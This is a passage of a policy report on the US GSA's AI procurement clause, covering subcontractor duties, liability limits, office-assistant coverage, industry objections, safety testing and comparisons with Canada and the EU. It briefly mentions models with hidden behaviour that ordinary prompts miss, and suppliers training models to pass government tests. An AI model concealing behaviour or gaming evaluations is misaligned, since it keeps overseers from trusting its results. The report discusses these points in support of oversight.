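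A small software firm offers a rival assistant that uses Claude on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic is the developer, Amazon is the operator, and the small firm fills the other two roles. Under the June draft, the firm would have had to persuade Anthropic and Amazon to accept government terms. If its order is worth $2 million a year, neither has much reason to rewrite its standard contract for the firm. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, made this point in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Its members often build on or use other companies' models and have no power to obtain information from the developer. A clause meant to control suppliers could thus have favored hyperscalers that fill all four roles themselves.

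The final clause drops the four definitions. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that duties now pass to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model, but that the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data. In the example, Amazon would still take on the duties because the claims pass through its machines. Anthropic might not if Amazon alone runs the model and Anthropic never receives the claims, even though Anthropic knows the most about the model's weaknesses. The small firm remains responsible to the agency and must use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers.

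The Google version avoids this gap but makes compliance harder to check. Contractors show that they comply partly through attestations from their subcontractors. When one company fills every role, it has no subcontractors to provide them, so the agency has to rely on the company's own documents and any tests the agency runs. Suspending the model is also more disruptive, because the agency could ask the small firm to replace Claude with another model on Amazon's cloud, but suspending Gemini would leave the agency without an assistant until it bought a different product.

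The limit on liability makes it riskier for an agency to drop a supplier. Suppose an agency has a $20 million order and terminates it for cause because the supplier broke the clause. If removing the model costs the agency $12 million, the supplier pays at most $5 million and the agency bears the other $7 million. The cap in this example is a quarter of the order's value, so on an order priced at $1 it would be 25 cents.

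### Assistants inside office software

The June draft exempted models "embedded in a common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models incidental to the main purpose of a purchase. These exemptions could have excluded the AI that most civil servants see every day, because Microsoft and Google build assistants into their office programs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement could not tell whether the exemptions covered assistants in business software, and asked GSA to confirm that they did. BSA, a software trade association, also wanted a wider exemption.

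According to Wiley, GSA's final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that use a language model, if the model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which agencies buy to draft and summarise their own documents, clearly fits that description. A word processor that uses a small model to suggest the next word is less clear-cut because a contracting officer might not consider the feature material.

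Whether the clause applies depends on the contract as well as the product. Agencies that joined Microsoft's free Copilot offer before October did so under agreements that predate the clause, and GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to amend those agreements. Officers have a reason to hesitate, because reopening an agreement would let Microsoft ask for something in return.

The June draft also protected suppliers from having to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. That protection has probably survived, since Will reports no change to it and the 2025 executive order told officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies lose little in practice by not seeing the weights, because few of them could learn much from billions of numbers. Testers in a specialist body such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could use the weights to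 look for hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but the clause gives them no right to access. For most agencies, the more serious limit is that the March draft asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that had never studied a particular risk would have had nothing to hand over and no duty to study it.

### Which objections succeeded

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft worried about how the draft would affect models that other companies had developed or published openly. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole proposal, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that a company offering a platform should not be held responsible for models it does not control.

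| Objection | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the proposal | Palantir | Rejected |
| Platform companies should not answer for other companies' models | Palantir | Mostly rejected, since the prime contractor remains responsible |
| Publishers of open models should not owe duties for data they never see | Nvidia, PSC (2026) | Accepted for flowdown |
| The definitions would give the government contractors' own material | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Largely accepted |
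| Contractors' internal use of AI should fall outside the clause | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Accepted, with some exceptions |
| Office assistants should be exempt | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, BSA | Rejected |
| "Government usage context" needs a definition | Lawfare | Accepted |
| The "unbiased AI" rules are vague and open to political use | Civil-liberties groups | Partly accepted |

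PSC, which represents companies that provide services to the government, also wanted GSA to phase in the clause. GSA made it compulsory three weeks after issuing the final text.

Suppliers did best on ownership. Under the June version, the government would have owned whatever a model produced, even if the output drew on a contractor's reference library. The final definition of government data excludes the underlying material of contractors and third parties. It also protects material the contractor develops independently after the contract begins.

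In a July letter, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, asked the government to protect open-weight models, partly because they help customers avoid lock-in. GSA exempted publishers of fully open models, those released with their code and training data as well as their weights, from the foreign-control rules that contractors must pass down to their suppliers. The exemption does not cover models released only as weights, which include most of the popular ones. Agencies that want an open model to avoid lock-in therefore have fewer to choose from.

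Some of GSA's caution about foreign models is understandable. Under the June criteria, no foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of government data, and no company under an adversary's control may supply the core model (Holland & Knight, 2026). These criteria resemble the EU's proposed tests for cloud providers, but also cover the model as well as the hosting. The criteria would count against many Chinese open-weight models even when a contractor runs them on its own machines in the United States.

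The definition of "government usage context" matters most when the supplier also does business with the people an agency deals with. Suppose hundreds of Treasury staff begin asking an assistant about one bank's bond holdings. No single question reveals a secret, but together the questions suggest an investigation, and the company running the assistant may also sell cloud services to that bank. According to Will's summary, the final clause covers records that support such an inference "alone or together". Jessica Tillipman, who had warned agencies about the $1 AI deals, had proposed a similar test at the July listening session.

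### What the clause requires on safety

The clause has some features of safety regulation. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. It may suspend the model at any time, and suppliers must report changes that weaken safeguards.

The clause allows agencies to test models but does not require them to. Agencies also do not have to publish results or refuse a model that performs badly. Suppliers do not have to test a model before release, assess its risks or hire an independent evaluator. By contrast, FedRAMP relies on outside assessors for cloud security.

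The tests would also measure the quality of an assistant more than the dangers of its underlying model. An agency might measure how often a benefits assistant misstates a rule, or whether it treats applicants with foreign names differently. The same model could pass those tests and still help an attacker find flaws in government software. US officials got access to Anthropic's most capable models before release through negotiations over the export-control order, not through a purchase.

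Incident reporting has a similar limit. The 72-hour rule in the March draft used federal information-security law's definition of an incident, which mainly covers threats to data and computer systems. Under that rule, a supplier might not have to report that its assistant had given thousands of veterans wrong advice about their pensions. The final clause requires suppliers to report material violations, but this would cover such errors only if they also broke one of the clause's terms.

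Some of the requirements missing from the clause fall on agencies instead. OMB's memo on high-impact AI requires them to test a system and assess its effects before using it, and the supplier's documents help them do so. But agencies know less about the model than the supplier does, and an agency with no AI specialists may have to copy the supplier's description into its assessment.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires more than the American clause. It applies to federal systems that make or support decisions about individuals, such as visa applications. Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. It must test the data for bias and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, obtain a review from a qualified expert, who may come from a university or an outside firm. When the department buys a commercial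 product, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it if an investigation requires that. The directive does not cover a chatbot that only drafts internal memos, and it places the duties on departments instead of AI developers. A benefits assistant that recommended decisions would need a published assessment and an expert review in Canada, whereas the American clause and OMB's memo would require an internal assessment.

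California is closer to Canada on risk assessment than GSA is. Its 2024 purchasing guidelines require state departments to assess the risk of generative AI before buying it, and suppliers must disclose when a product contains it. The guidelines do not call for an outside evaluation.

### Procurement as a form of regulation

Supporters of regulating AI through government contracts can point to GSA's speed. Its clause went from first draft to compulsory in a little over seven months, without needing a vote in Congress. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A contract clause is also easier to change. GSA rewrote this one twice in response to comments, whereas correcting a poorly drafted law can take years.

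Government contracts can also affect other customers. If a supplier builds a way to compare model versions into its product for federal agencies, it can offer the same feature to a hospital or a bank at little extra cost. Zava recommends that private companies copy the clause's structure when they next renew their contracts, but cautions that they lack GSA's bargaining power. The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, including those that users accept with a click, and few private customers could negotiate that.

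GSA moved quickly partly by postponing the procedures that make regulators answerable to the public. To make an ordinary rule, a federal agency has to publish a proposal, respond to significant comments and defend the result in court if someone sues. GSA gave outsiders some influence by seeking comments on both drafts, but it put the clause into force before completing a formal rulemaking. Enforcement is even less public, because a contracting officer who finds a violation can settle it privately with the supplier. The March draft treated the government's tests and methods as its own confidential data. This stops suppliers from training a model to pass, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside to check whether the government tests models fairly.

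That secrecy matters because the clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports tests for bias but finds this term dangerously vague. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thinks an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. An agency might decide that accurate answers about climate change or vaccines were ideological and suspend the model without ever publicly explaining the result. Using contracts to demand safer AI carries the risk that a different government could use the same contracts to demand something else.

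The next administration could also drop the clause. A deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule, which would be harder to undo. In autumn 2024, the Biden administration issued detailed instructions on buying AI responsibly, and the Trump administration replaced them about six months later. A law would be more durable, and it can apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government. Crowell & Moring reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

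Suppliers can also decline to sell. Some warned GSA that they might look for government work outside its contracts, and Palantir argued that the clause would make those contracts much less valuable. Early evidence suggests that the final terms did not drive away the largest developers. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA includes the agency's AI terms, and Wilkinson reported Anthropic's renewal a week after the clause became compulsory. But they stayed partly because GSA asked for little that they did not already do. If it demanded independent testing before each release, a developer might decide that a discounted federal contract was not worth the delay. The EU's AI Office can demand tests from every developer that sells in Europe and fine those that refuse, whereas GSA can only stop buying from a company that declines its terms.
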